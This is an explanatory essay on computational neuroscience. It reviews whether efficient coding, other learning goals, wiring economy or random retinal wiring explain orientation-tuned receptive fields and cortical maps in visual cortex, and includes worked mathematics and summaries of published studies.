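Beyond V1, neurons respond to textures, shapes and whole objects, and it is harder to say what an efficient code should look like. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) describes a network that repeats one simple step in each of its 11 layers. Each layer applies nine fixed filters, eight of them oriented, and discards the sign of the oriented filters' outputs. It then uses principal component analysis to find the combinations of outputs that vary most over natural images, and passes these to the next layer. The network learns without labels or backpropagation.

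Principal components failed to explain V1, but this network does not need them to discover locality and orientation, because its fixed filters already supply both. Each layer also discards signs, so correlations between its outputs reflect relations among edges that correlations between pixels would miss. The network's aim also differs from that of whitening, which gives every component equal power. The network keeps the most variable components and drops the rest. Passi and colleagues justify this with an argument by Hermundstad and colleagues that, when the brain has to estimate complex features from few samples, it should devote more resources to the features that vary most.

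After training on 10,000 images, the later layers responded to textures, shapes and objects. To test whether these features meant anything to people, the researchers showed participants a group of images that activated a unit either strongly or least. The participants then chose which of two other groups matched. They were right 87 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy was 68 per cent for an untrained network of the same design and 96 per cent for one trained with labels on a million images. It was 60 per cent when only the last layer had learned, so repeating the learning across layers matters. People also recognised the more variable features faster, though the correlation was modest (a rank correlation of 0.37).

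The network's activity also predicted brain scans of people looking at photographs. With only 1,000 training images, learning from image statistics gave much better predictions than no training, and additional training with labels improved the later layers further. This combination also did much better than training with labels alone, but that advantage disappeared with 10,000 images. Image statistics may thus give a visual system a good start when it has seen few images, but Passi and colleagues still needed labels for accurate object recognition and the best predictions of brain activity. Because they built the oriented filters into the network, their results don't explain why V1 has such filters.

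## Would other goals produce the same receptive fields?

Sparse coding predicts localised, oriented, bandpass receptive fields, and simple cells in V1 have them. This match supports efficient coding as the explanation only if other goals would have been less likely to produce the same fields. Suppose a system built for efficient coding would have oriented fields 90 per cent of the time, and a system built for another purpose only 10 per cent of the time. Finding oriented fields then raises the odds in favour of efficient coding ninefold. If both would have them 90 per cent of the time, the finding doesn't change the odds.

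### Curvature from shading

Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1962 that cells in the cat's visual cortex respond better to oriented bars and edges than to spots, and most researchers came to assume that these cells detect the boundaries of objects. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, questioned this because boundaries are rare in images, yet most cells in the visual cortex prefer bars and edges. The cells also respond, more weakly, to texture and gradual changes in brightness, and these responses might carry useful information.

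These receptive fields could, for example, help to measure the shape of a surface. A matte surface is brightest where it faces the light, so brightness varies across a curved surface even if its colour is uniform. The curvature at a point depends on the direction of measurement, as on a cylinder, which is curved around its circumference but straight along its length. The largest and smallest values are called the principal curvatures, and their directions are always at right angles. Estimating these curvatures and directions from an image is difficult because the shading also depends on where the light comes from.

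A simple case shows how a striped receptive field could help. Imagine looking straight down on a gentle ridge whose height falls by $\kappa x^2/2$ at a distance $x$ from the crest, where $\kappa$ is the curvature. If the light arrives at an angle $\phi$ from the vertical, tilted across the ridge, the brightness near the crest is approximately

$$I(x) \approx \cos\phi + \kappa x \sin\phi - \tfrac12 \kappa^2 x^2 \cos\phi.$$

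Suppose a field over the ridge has one strip along the crest and one at distance $d$ on either side, with weights $-\tfrac12, 1, -\tfrac12$. The first two terms cancel and the response is $\tfrac12\kappa^2 d^2\cos\phi$, so doubling the curvature quadruples it. A physiologist would call this unit a bar detector, although there is no bar in the image. The unit cannot measure curvature on its own, because its response also depends on the light and is the same for a ridge and a valley, so a network would have to combine several units.

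Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to estimate the curvature of surfaces from their shading. Its input units had centre-surround receptive fields, like the cells that supply the visual cortex. These units fed a hidden layer, which fed output units that represented the principal curvatures and their orientation. The training images showed simple geometrical surfaces with smooth shading, and a learning algorithm adjusted the weights to reduce the output error. The hidden units developed receptive fields surprisingly similar to those of cortical cells known as bar and edge detectors, which nobody had previously associated with shading.

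In this network we know the function of the tuning, because training favoured it only for its effect on the curvature estimates. An experimenter who recorded a hidden unit's responses to bars and edges would probably have guessed the wrong function. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that one also needs to know a cell's projective field, the pattern of connections it makes with cells at later stages. Two cells with identical receptive fields could contribute to different computations if one sends signals to cells that represent outlines and the other to cells that represent curvature. The projective field is evidence about how a signal is used, but in an animal it would not be enough to establish what evolution favoured.

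The network shows that a different goal can lead to similar fields, but it doesn't show that V1 computes curvature. Because the network didn't learn from photographs, the statistics of natural scenes cannot be the only source of such fields. Perhaps filters that compare brightness in neighbouring strips are useful for many visual tasks.

### Why so many learning rules agree

For networks that do learn from photographs, there is a more precise explanation. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, showed that sparse coding, ICA and several models of learning in real neurons all use versions of one rule. Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when the cells at both ends are active together. Let $x$ be the inputs to a cell, $w$ its weights, $u = w \cdot x$ its summed input and $y = g(u)$ its response. If the weights change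 in proportion to $x\,h(y)$, then

$$\Delta w \propto x\, f(u), \qquad f(u) = h(g(u)).$$

Learning depends only on $f$, which combines the cell's response and learning functions. A cell that responds linearly and learns nonlinearly, as in ICA, can therefore develop the same receptive field as one that responds nonlinearly and learns linearly, as in sparse coding with a single unit.

Let $F$ be the function whose slope is $f$. Changing the weights in the direction of $x f(u)$ then increases $F(u)$ fastest. Over many images, the rule therefore tends to maximise the average of $F(u)$, as long as something limits the total strength of the weights.

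Whitening makes the outcome similar for many choices of $f$. After whitening, the summed input has the same variance for every set of weights of equal total strength, so the rule can select among filters only by the shape of their output distributions. In natural images, localised oriented filters have outputs with especially long tails. Suppose a cell learns only when its summed input exceeds 2 standard deviations, with $f(u) = u - 2$ above that threshold and zero below it. If the summed input follows a bell curve, the average of $F$ is 0.0029. For a Laplace distribution with the same variance, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, the average is 0.0148, about five times as much. With the threshold at zero, both averages would be 0.25, so the rule would not favour either distribution.

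Brito and Gerstner tried ten functions on whitened photographs. Seven produced localised, oriented fields, including those that correspond to ICA, to three kinds of sparse coding or thresholded response, and to a model of plasticity fitted to recordings from visual cortex. The same reasoning explains the exceptions. Reversing the sign of any of the seven functions makes learning favour short tails, and the resulting fields looked random. A linear function is sensitive only to variance, which whitening has made equal in every direction. Functions with $f(u) = f(-u)$ produced localised fields without a preferred orientation. So not every learning rule produces localised, oriented fields, but roughly half of the possible functions should favour long tails.

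A single cell with no competitors can learn an oriented field in this way. The learning doesn't require a population in which few cells are active, or more cells than inputs, though competition makes the fields more varied. The input can matter more than the rule. When the images were only partly whitened, as in Olshausen and Field's original work, a network of four cells learned fields that covered most of the patch, while networks of 50 and 1,000 cells learned localised fields. Brito and Gerstner therefore think modellers who want to match the exact shapes of V1 fields should pay more attention to network size and preprocessing than to the choice of penalty.

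The rule also produces realistic responses from other inputs. Recordings of speech produced fields limited to certain frequencies and times, like those of auditory neurons. Images that did not overlap between the two eyes produced cells driven by one eye, as in animals with misaligned eyes. These results support a central claim of efficient coding, that the statistics of the input shape the fields. But they also make the fields weaker evidence of a goal, because the average of $F$ is a by-product of how cells respond and learn, and maximising it need not benefit the animal.

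### Prediction, slowness and recognition

Other researchers have started from goals that differ more obviously from efficient coding. Singer, Teramoto and colleagues (2018), in *Sensory cortex is optimized for prediction of future input*, trained a network to predict the next frame of a film (40 milliseconds) from the previous seven (280 milliseconds). Prediction could help an animal compensate for delays in its nervous system. The films showed animals moving in natural settings, and a penalty on the weights favoured networks with few connections. The network's hidden units developed localised, oriented receptive fields.

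Another candidate is slowness, which favours outputs that change slowly even when the pixels change fast, such as the identity of a moving object. *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells* cites several studies that used this goal to model complex cells, which respond to an edge of a given orientation almost regardless of its exact position. Training a network to recognise objects can also produce oriented filters. AlexNet, which won a major image-classification contest in 2012, learned many in its first layer. Its designers had limited each filter to a small part of the image, so the network learned the filters' orientation but not their locality.

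However, these goals lead to different predictions. In *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning*, Lies, Häfner and Bethge (2014) compared two methods that differed only in whether they maximised slowness or sparseness. The resulting filters had substantially different shapes, contrary to earlier claims that either principle could account for complex cells.

The models' fields also differ in timing. Real V1 fields are most sensitive to very recent input and less so to older input. The fields in Singer and colleagues' network have this asymmetry. When they trained a sparse coding model on the same films, its fields resembled V1 in space but not in time. The sparse coding model describes a whole clip at once, so the latest frame has no special role, but for prediction that frame is usually the most useful. Networks that predicted better also had more realistic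 fields.

*Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* (Klavinskis-Whiting, King and Harper, 2026) extended the approach to three groups of units meant to correspond to V1, the next visual area (V2) and the motion-sensitive area MT. Each higher group predicts the activity of the group below. The first group again developed striped fields, and the full model matched several tuning properties and responses to natural stimuli better than the alternatives tested. This is good evidence for prediction as a model of the motion pathway, but much of it comes from those matches rather than from the striped fields.

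Even among static models, how sharply units are tuned is more informative than whether they are tuned at all. In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, a linear autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder and a sparse coding network all learned oriented filters from a million image patches. Units in the sparse coding network responded to a narrower range of orientations than units in the other two, probably because they compete with one another. But narrower tuning is not always more realistic. According to *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, several sparsity penalties produce mostly sharply tuned units, while cells in macaque V1 range fairly evenly from sharp to broad tuning.

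### How much does orientation tuning save?

One can also ask how much more efficient oriented filters make the code. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured this with the multi-information, the total statistical dependence among the outputs $y_i$ of a set of filters:

$$I = \sum_i H(y_i) - H(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

The multi-information of a set of filter outputs is the sum of their individual entropies minus their joint entropy, and it is zero if the outputs are independent. The joint entropy is very hard to estimate for images. Eichhorn and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling every set of filters so that it leaves the joint entropy unchanged. The difference in multi-information between two sets is then the difference in their summed individual entropies, which can be estimated reliably.

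They used about 40,000 patches of 7 by 7 pixels from photographs taken around Bristol. They chose this collection because earlier researchers had reported an especially large advantage for ICA on it. Their baseline was random whitening, which uses filters of no particular shape to remove correlations. It removed 3.13 bits per output for grey images and 4.07 for colour. The table shows how much more the other filters removed, and what share of the total reduction this was.

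| Filters | Grey images | Colour images |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric whitening (centre-surround fields) | 0.026 bits (0.8%) | 0.059 bits (1.4%) |
| Principal components | 0.035 bits (1.1%) | 0.063 bits (1.5%) |
| ICA (localised, oriented fields) | 0.077 bits (2.4%) | 0.135 bits (3.2%) |

For grey images, centre-surround whitening already achieves about 98 per cent of the redundancy reduction that ICA does. ICA's relative advantage did not grow with larger image patches. Its gain over whitening is much smaller than others had reported from the same photographs, which was 20 per cent for grey images and over 100 per cent for colour. Eichhorn and colleagues could not find the cause of the discrepancy, but they published their code and had tested their estimators on artificial data.

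ICA did worse than principal components when Eichhorn and colleagues rounded each output to a limited number of levels and measured how accurately they could reconstruct the pixels. For the same error, principal components needed up to 1 bit less per output than the better of two versions of ICA. Rounding narrows each image down to a small box in pixel space, which has square corners for principal components because their axes are at right angles. ICA's oblique axes produce a slanted box, which contains points farther from its centre than a square-cornered box of the same volume, so reconstruction errors can be larger.

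The shape of the filters matters so little because much of the structure left after whitening is variation in contrast that all the filters share. After whitening, each patch is a point in a space with one dimension per output. Eichhorn and colleagues fitted a model in which the probability of a patch depends only on its distance from the origin, which is roughly its overall contrast. Rotating the filters makes no difference to this model, so orientation plays no role in it. With only two parameters, it saved 0.287 bits per output on grey images relative to random whitening, compared with 0.088 for ICA. Divisive normalisation like Simoncelli and Schwartz's can reduce the shared variation in contrast. In preliminary work, combining it with orientation tuning brought an improvement of about 10 per cent, and normalisation alone was only 2 per cent worse.

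These results fit well with Brito and Gerstner's. A learning rule can find oriented filters reliably because they are the best available, even if they are only slightly better than the rest. Such a small advantage makes it less likely that V1 has oriented cells mainly to reduce redundancy. But natural selection can favour small advantages. Bits are also an imperfect measure of value, since the structure that distinguishes two textures may amount to few bits and still matter to the animal. Eichhorn and colleagues tested linear filters and expect nonlinear models to show a clearer benefit. They explicitly do not rule out higher-order redundancy as the main influence on cortical fields.

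### Which errors matter?

Information theory measures how much uncertainty a response removes, regardless of what the uncertainty is about. Park and Pillow (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding*, make this choice explicit by minimising a loss instead of maximising information. The loss assigns a penalty to the posterior distribution, which is the probabilities of the possible stimuli given the response. Maximising information is the special case in which the loss is the posterior's entropy.

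In one of their examples, a stimulus has two independent components, each with a standard deviation of 10. Three codes leave different amounts of uncertainty about them:

| Standard deviations left | Product | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | **10** | 11 | 101 |
| 2 and 7 | 14 | **9** | 53 |
| 5 and 5 | 25 | 10 | **50** |

For bell-shaped distributions, the entropy depends on the product, so the code in the top row transmits the most information, even though it carries none about one component. The middle code has the lowest total deviation, and the bottom code has the lowest total variance. The best code depends on which errors harm the animal.

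The loss also determines whether a retina should whiten. Park and Pillow consider losses that sum the posterior's standard deviations, each raised to a power $p$. A larger $p$ penalises large uncertainties more heavily. When the noise is white and weak enough that every frequency is worth transmitting, the output power of their optimal code is proportional to $S(f)^{p/(p+2)}$, where $S(f)$ is the power of the scene. As $p$ approaches zero, the code maximises information and the output is white. Setting $p = 2$ minimises the mean squared error. A scene with power $1/f^2$ then gives an output with power $1/f$, so the best code removes only part of the correlation. Incomplete whitening, like that of the marmoset's ganglion cells, therefore does not necessarily mean that the code is inefficient.

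Park and Pillow also reanalysed the response curve of Laughlin's fly. This time the loss is the average of $|c - \hat c|^p$, where $\hat c$ is the best estimate of the contrast $c$ from the response. With many response levels, each covers a range of contrast inversely proportional to the slope of the curve, and the typical error grows with that range. Minimising the average loss leads to

$$\frac{dr}{dc} \propto P(c)^{1/(1+p)}.$$

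When $p$ approaches zero, this is Laughlin's rule, in which the slope is proportional to how common a contrast is. When $p = \tfrac12$, the slope is proportional to that frequency raised to the power two-thirds. If one contrast is one-eighth as common as another, Laughlin's rule makes the curve one-eighth as steep there, while the new rule makes it one-quarter as steep. Under the new rule, the cell uses its middle levels more often than its extreme ones.

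The curve for $p = \tfrac12$ fits the ten measured points better, reducing the root-mean-square deviation from 0.051 to 0.015 on a scale where the full response is 1. Schaffner and colleagues had independently derived the same exponent for an animal that repeatedly chooses between two options and tries to maximise its reward. However, $\tfrac12$ was the smallest positive exponent that Park and Pillow tried, so a value between 0 and $\tfrac12$ might fit better. The result also depends on measuring errors on Laughlin's contrast scale. Natural contrasts still determine the curve in the new account, but the fly's cell is no longer a clear example of maximising information.

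The freedom to choose a loss makes the theory harder to test. For the fly's H1 neuron, Park and Pillow found the best match at $p = 5.75$ when they assumed the bell-shaped distribution used in the experiment, and at $p = 8.5$ when they assumed that extreme movements were more common. They present these numbers as descriptions of one recording rather than estimates of what the neuron is for, and they acknowledge that several combinations of loss and constraint may explain the same data. A fitted loss is informative only if something else supports it, such as evidence of how harmful different behavioural mistakes are.

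### Seeing in order to act

Critics have long objected that animals see in order to act, and don't need to transmit or reconstruct pictures. Simoncelli partly agrees, and suggests that Bayesian decision theory could combine the statistics of the environment with the animal's task. But he rejects the complaint that information theory is irrelevant because bits don't matter to brains. Bits are only a unit of measurement, and an animal can't act on information it has lost.

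The number of neurons in the cortex poses a more specific problem. According to Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, the two human optic nerves have just over 2 million fibres, while V1 probably has about a billion neurons. The cortex therefore seems to have a much larger capacity than the optic nerves. Since it cannot create information about the scene, redundancy must rise. Barlow had hoped to avoid this conclusion by assuming that most cortical cells hardly ever fire, but he found no convincing evidence that so many cells are nearly silent.

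Simoncelli replies that the argument assumes all neurons have the same capacity. Cortical cells tend to fire less than retinal ones and may use a different code, perhaps spread over longer times. He also argues that correlated responses don't refute the hypothesis, because physical constraints may prevent full independence. Taken alone, this reply would let the hypothesis fit almost any result. He makes a more testable suggestion that dependence between responses should fall from one stage to the next, and cites recordings in which Chechik and colleagues found this in the auditory system.

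Barlow came to think that he and Attneave had overemphasised compression. To learn what predicts food or danger, an animal has to estimate how often things happen, and a compressed code makes this difficult. Ten on-off cells can label 1,024 situations, but if the code uses every pattern equally often, each cell is on half the time. No single cell's activity then shows how often a particular situation occurs, and estimates from the combined activity are unreliable. In a simple model, Gardner-Medwin and Barlow found that counting $R$ situations accurately takes about $R$ cells, far more than the $\log_2 R$ needed to label them.

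Barlow now argued that the brain should recognise redundancy and make it explicit, which may require more neurons. He still saw advantages in keeping few of them active at once, because each active cell would then signal something important and different situations would share fewer cells. Independent responses also make it easier to judge whether events coincide by chance, so sparse, independent responses could be valuable for learning even without a bottleneck.

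Good evidence supports efficient coding's claim that the statistics of natural images do much to determine which receptive fields a visual system can learn. But those statistics have this effect under many different objectives, so oriented fields are poor evidence that V1 exists to transmit information efficiently. Simoncelli himself thought efficient coding was unlikely to suffice as the only principle of sensory design.

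## Could tuning be a byproduct of wiring or learning?

The explanations of oriented receptive fields so far, from sparse coding to prediction, differ on what the fields are useful for, but all of them depend on the fields being useful. The fields could instead be a byproduct of how the retina connects to the cortex, or of how networks learn. Evolutionary biologists have long argued about this kind of possibility.

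### Spandrels

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, began with the central dome of St Mark's Cathedral in Venice. The dome rests on rounded arches, and where two arches meet at a right angle they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. A dome on rounded arches has to have spandrels, but the artists fitted mosaics into these four so well that the spaces seem to have been designed for the mosaics.

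Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of getting such cases backwards. They said these biologists tended to divide an animal into traits, think of a use for each one, and think of another if the first failed. They agreed that natural selection was the most important mechanism of evolution. But a trait can also spread by chance, or come about because selection changed something else. *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to get up from the ground, but the legs could have shrunk as a side effect of growth that enlarged the head and hind legs.

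One of their examples was an experiment by Barash, who placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates less each time, and Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity while it can still mean fewer offspring for them. But the males may just have learned that the dummy was harmless. Barash could have tested this by showing it to other males for the first time after the eggs were laid.

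An adaptationist therefore has to derive a testable prediction that the byproduct explanation doesn't share, not just find a plausible use. Gould and Lewontin describe an example from Seilacher's work on shells. Many molluscs have similar V-shaped patterns of ridges or colour, including clams that live buried in sediment, where the colours are hidden. In one species the pattern works as camouflage, and it varies much less between individuals of that species. We would expect this if selection removes variants that spoil the camouflage.

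Queller (1995) calls the essay a polemic and thinks Maynard Smith, Mayr and Williams effectively answered its arguments against adaptationism. But a biologist who thinks most traits are adaptations still needs evidence about the particular trait.

### Cortical columns

When an electrode goes straight down into V1 of a cat or monkey, the cells along its path tend to prefer the same orientation and the same eye. Neuroscientists call such a vertical group of similar cells a column. Ocular dominance columns, whose cells respond mainly to one eye, form stripes about 400 micrometres wide in macaques. Preferred orientation mostly changes gradually across the surface, except at points called pinwheels, which are surrounded by cells preferring every orientation.

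According to *The Death of the Cortical Column?* (Haueis, 2020), the success of this research led many neuroscientists to see the column as the basic building block of the cortex, performing the same computation everywhere. Criticism grew from the 1990s and culminated in a 2005 review by Horton and Adams, who called the column "a structure without a function" in the title.

Their best-known evidence came from squirrel monkeys. *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes* recounts that some of these monkeys have ocular dominance columns like a macaque's and others have none. One animal had clear columns in only part of V1. Researchers first presumed that the columns serve depth vision, but recordings suggested that V1 neurons in a squirrel monkey could support it too. By Seilacher's standard, so much variation suggests that the columns matter little for sight.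 A proper test would compare the depth vision of monkeys with and without columns.

Columns are also easy to overlook. Neuroscientists widely believed that mice had none. But in *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex*, Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues (2025) recorded thousands of V1 cells in each of nine mice and found clusters of cells that preferred the eye on the same side of the head. The clusters were about 160 micrometres across and continued into the layers above and below. Comparable clusters did not appear when the researchers shuffled the eye preferences among the cells. Mice still seem to lack an orientation map, though. Their orientation-tuned cells are intermingled in what researchers call a salt-and-pepper arrangement.

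Haueis argues that the word "column" refers to several kinds of structure with no common function, so one kind could have a function even if another does not. The tuning of cells in a useless column could still be useful. Mice have orientation tuning without orientation columns, so the arrangement of cells and their tuning need separate explanations.

### Saving wire

One explanation for the arrangement is that it saves wire. The long fibres that connect neurons take up space, use energy and delay signals. In *Maps in the Brain*, Chklovskii and Koulakov (2004) imagine scrambling the positions of all the cells in a cortical area while keeping every connection. Each cell would still receive the same inputs and respond in the same way, so the circuit would do the same job. Only the length of the fibres would change, if we ignore chemicals that diffuse between cells. They conclude that if selection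 favoured a particular map, it must have been because the map saves wire.

Chklovskii and Koulakov, in *Ocular dominance patterns in mammalian visual cortex*, had earlier worked out when columns save wire. Suppose cells lie on a square grid, half of them belong to each eye, and each cell needs inputs from three cells of its own eye and one of the other eye. If the eyes alternate in stripes two rows wide, every cell has these four neighbours and needs 4 units of wire. In a more mixed layout, only two of the four nearest neighbours belong to the cell's own eye, so one connection has to reach a diagonal neighbour and the total rises to $3 + \sqrt{2} \approx 4.41$. If each cell instead needs two inputs from each eye, the mixed layout takes 4 units and the stripes take 4.41. More generally, grouping cells by eye saves wire whenever the numbers of same-eye and other-eye connections differ, and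 an even mixture is best when they are equal.

The theory also predicts that, when each cell has many connections, stripes break up into patches where one eye drives less than about 40 per cent of the cells. This agrees with the patterns in macaque and Cebus monkeys. Because the prediction could easily have failed, its success is better evidence than a plausible story about depth vision. But models of how columns develop had already produced realistic patterns without minimising wire.

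The case is weaker for orientation maps. Koulakov and Chklovskii (2001), in *Orientation preference patterns in mammalian visual cortex*, showed that pinwheels, which looked like accidents of development, can shorten connections, but only under some connection rules. *Coverage, continuity, and visual cortical architecture* adds that fully minimising wire length produces either stripes without pinwheels or a perfectly regular lattice of pinwheels. The maps looked realistic only when the minimisation stopped early.

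If the theory is right, columns serve to save wire, which would explain why they have no obvious effect on sight. Some squirrel monkeys may lack columns because their connections are different, or because the saving is too small for selection to keep columns in every animal. But the theory takes the connections as given, so it doesn't explain why the cells are tuned to orientation.

### Orientation tuning by chance

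Wässle and colleagues noticed that the layout of the retina could produce orientation tuning almost by itself. Soodak developed the idea into a model in 1987, and Ringach revived it in 2004. Ringach (2007), in *On the Origin of the Functional Architecture of the Cortex*, describes a simple version for the cat:

1. The ON ganglion cells form a slightly irregular grid on the retina, and so do the OFF cells. The two grids are independent, except that two cells can't occupy the same place. An ON cell's nearest neighbour is therefore often an OFF cell.
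2. Each ganglion cell passes its signal through the thalamus to the cortex, and the connections roughly preserve the positions of the cells.
3. Each cortical cell adds up the inputs that arrive near it, giving less weight to those farther away. Only a few contribute strongly.
4. If the strongest two are an ON cell and a neighbouring OFF cell, the cortical cell has a light-preferring region beside a dark-preferring one. It responds best to an edge that runs between them.

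The tuning is easy to calculate for one such pair. Let the centres of the two fields be a distance $d$ apart, and let each be a round Gaussian blob of width $\sigma$. We can ignore the weaker surrounds. For striped patterns of spatial frequency $f$, turned by an angle $\theta$ from the best orientation, the amplitude of the response is proportional to

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}\,\big|\sin(\pi f d \cos\theta)\big|.$$

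The first factor comes from the blur of the blobs and is the same for every orientation. The second comes from subtracting one blob from the other. If the cells are a quarter of a cycle apart ($fd = \tfrac14$), the second factor is 0.71 at the best orientation, 0.38 when the stripes are turned by 60 degrees, and zero at 90 degrees, where both blobs always receive the same light. Neither blob has a preferred orientation, and the model contains no natural images, learning or measure of efficiency.

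The model also produces a map of preferred orientations. Neighbouring cortical cells receive almost the same inputs, so they usually prefer similar orientations. The preferred orientation can change over a short distance where the strongest inputs switch from one pair of retinal cells to another. Ringach's simulations contained pinwheels, and Soodak had already found that the pattern repeats at roughly the distance seen in real cortex.

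Several observations support the model. Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1963 that kittens without visual experience already have orientation-tuned cells and that these cells cluster by preference. Simple cells often have two side-by-side regions, which is what an ON–OFF pair would produce. Blocking the ON cells prevents normal orientation tuning from developing, which makes sense if the tuning depends on such pairs.

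However, Ringach acknowledges that the regions in the model's receptive fields are less elongated than those in real simple cells. Chance pairing can therefore explain why a cell prefers some orientation better than it can explain the exact shape of the cell's receptive field.

Chance wiring has had more trouble explaining the maps. Schottdorf, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture*, counted the pinwheels in a square whose side is the typical distance between neighbouring columns with the same preference. The averages were 3.14 in ferrets, 3.24 in cats, 3.08 in tree shrews and 3.12 in galagos (small primates). Chance wiring predicts $2\sqrt3 \approx 3.46$ for perfectly hexagonal retinal grids. Making the grids irregular left the number about the same or raised it, and the most realistic simulated retinas also produced too many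 pinwheels.

Tree shrews pose another problem, because the layer of their V1 that receives input from the thalamus has no orientation tuning. Their cortex computes orientation at a later stage, yet has almost the same layout as a cat's. Schottdorf and colleagues conclude that the common layout is a sign of optimisation. Their preferred model correctly predicts a density of $\pi$, but it does so through interactions among millions of cortical cells during development. These findings are evidence against chance wiring as the source of the whole map, but they don't show that natural selection favoured the layout, and the first bias towards an orientation in a young cat could still have come from the retina.

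Rodents could fit the model if their cells had fewer inputs. Ringach suggests that a cell with about two randomly chosen inputs would get one ON and one OFF input about half the time. Neighbouring cells would draw different pairs, so their preferences would be unrelated, producing a salt-and-pepper arrangement. But Lee, Jang and Paik (2016), in *Feedforward convergence between retina and primary visual cortex*, estimated from measured rat retinas that the model's orientation map would repeat over too long a distance to look like salt and pepper. Song, Jang and Paik (2019), in *Development of periodic and salt-and-pepper orientation maps from a common retinal origin*, later attributed the difference between species to the sizes of the retina and V1. According to *Visual cortical areas of the mouse*, random connections within the cortex may also be enough to produce tuning if strong excitation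 and inhibition cancel out. Chance could therefore explain tuning in rodents too, but perhaps not through ON–OFF pairs.

### Learning before the eyes open

Some animals have tuned neurons before they have seen anything, so visual experience can't be the only source of tuning, but the tuning could still be learned. Before the eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity spread across the retina, passing any one place about once every two minutes in ferrets. *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* (Behpour, Field and Albert, 2021) reviews simulations in which an efficient coding algorithm trained on such waves developed filters like those of V1 cells. The brain could therefore use the same learning rule before and after the eyes open, with the waves as the first training images.

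Retinal waves in one eye are not correlated with those in the other, so training on them could not teach cells to compare the two eyes. Yet primates have nearly the adult proportion of disparity-tuned cells within days of birth. Behpour and colleagues therefore hypothesize that the training comes from activity in the LGN, which is correlated between the layers that serve the two eyes.

Ringach has a different objection to learning as the source of the first receptive fields. Many models begin with overlapping ON and OFF inputs that gradually compete for territory, but the first simple cells in kittens already have separate ON and OFF regions. This counts against those models but not against all forms of early learning. To distinguish chance wiring from early learning, one could map the ganglion cells in a patch of retina and check whether their positions predict the preferences of the cortical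 cells they supply, an experiment similar to one Ringach proposed.

### Learning common features first

Learning could produce a code that looks efficient even if nothing in the system requires efficiency. People notice small changes in orientation more easily near horizontal and vertical than near the diagonals. Horizontal and vertical edges are also more common in the environment, so the usual explanation is that the brain devotes more of its limited resources to common orientations.

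Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, looked for the same pattern in three artificial networks trained to classify photographs. VGG16 and ResNet18 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, and the third was a vision transformer, which largely does without such filters. The researchers showed the networks striped patches at different orientations and measured how much each layer's activations $y_i$ changed when the orientation $\theta$ changed slightly:

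$$D(\theta) = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \theta}\right)^2.$$

All three networks were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical orientations, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers. The networks had no internal noise during the test, and their inner layers had more units than the images had pixels, so they did not have the resource limits that normally justify an efficient code.

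In control tests, networks with random initial weights did not show the pattern, and shuffling the weights of trained networks destroyed it. When Benjamin and colleagues retrained convolutional networks on photographs rotated by 45 degrees, the networks became more sensitive to diagonals and less sensitive to horizontal and vertical, but some of the original preference for horizontal and vertical remained. The square grid on which these networks process images may be part of the reason, since the researchers found that one common way of combining neighbouring positions on it favours horizontal and vertical. They did not run this test on the transformer, because retraining it was too expensive.

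Colour avoids the problem of the grid. ResNet18 was more sensitive to hues that were common in its training photographs. When the researchers shifted every hue by 90 degrees around the colour wheel and retrained the network, its sensitivity shifted to match. This is strong evidence that the training images determined the pattern, although the published curves come from a single network in each condition.

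### Why common features come first

To explain the result, Benjamin and colleagues analysed linear networks, which only multiply their inputs by weights. The simplest has one weight matrix $W$ and learns to reproduce an image $x$ as $Wx$. The identity matrix solves this task perfectly by copying every pixel, so the task doesn't require the network to favour any part of the image.

Describe each image by the strengths $a_i$ of its principal components, and let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of $a_i$. (The paper calls $\lambda_i$ a standard deviation, but its equations require a variance.) If the network reproduces component $i$ with gain $\sigma_i$, the error in that component is $(1-\sigma_i)a_i$. Half the average squared error is then

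$$E = \tfrac12 \sum_i \lambda_i (1-\sigma_i)^2.$$

Gradient descent changes each gain in proportion to the slope of $E$, so

$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \sigma_i} = \lambda_i(1-\sigma_i), \qquad \sigma_i(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda_i t},$$

if all gains start at zero. Every gain approaches 1, but components with more variance get there sooner. The table compares one component with a variance of 4 and another with a variance of 1.

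| Training time $t$ | Gain, variance 4 | Gain, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 |

The sensitivity $D$ to a component is the square of its gain. At $t = 0.5$, the network is nearly five times as sensitive to the first component as to the second, although it could copy both perfectly.

Additional layers make the difference sharper. With two layers, the equation becomes $d\sigma_i/dt = 2\lambda_i\sigma_i(1-\sigma_i)$, so a gain grows slowly while it is small, then quickly, then slowly again. If both gains start at 0.01, the first component reaches a gain of one half at $t = 0.57$. The second is still at 0.03 then and doesn't reach one half until $t = 2.3$.

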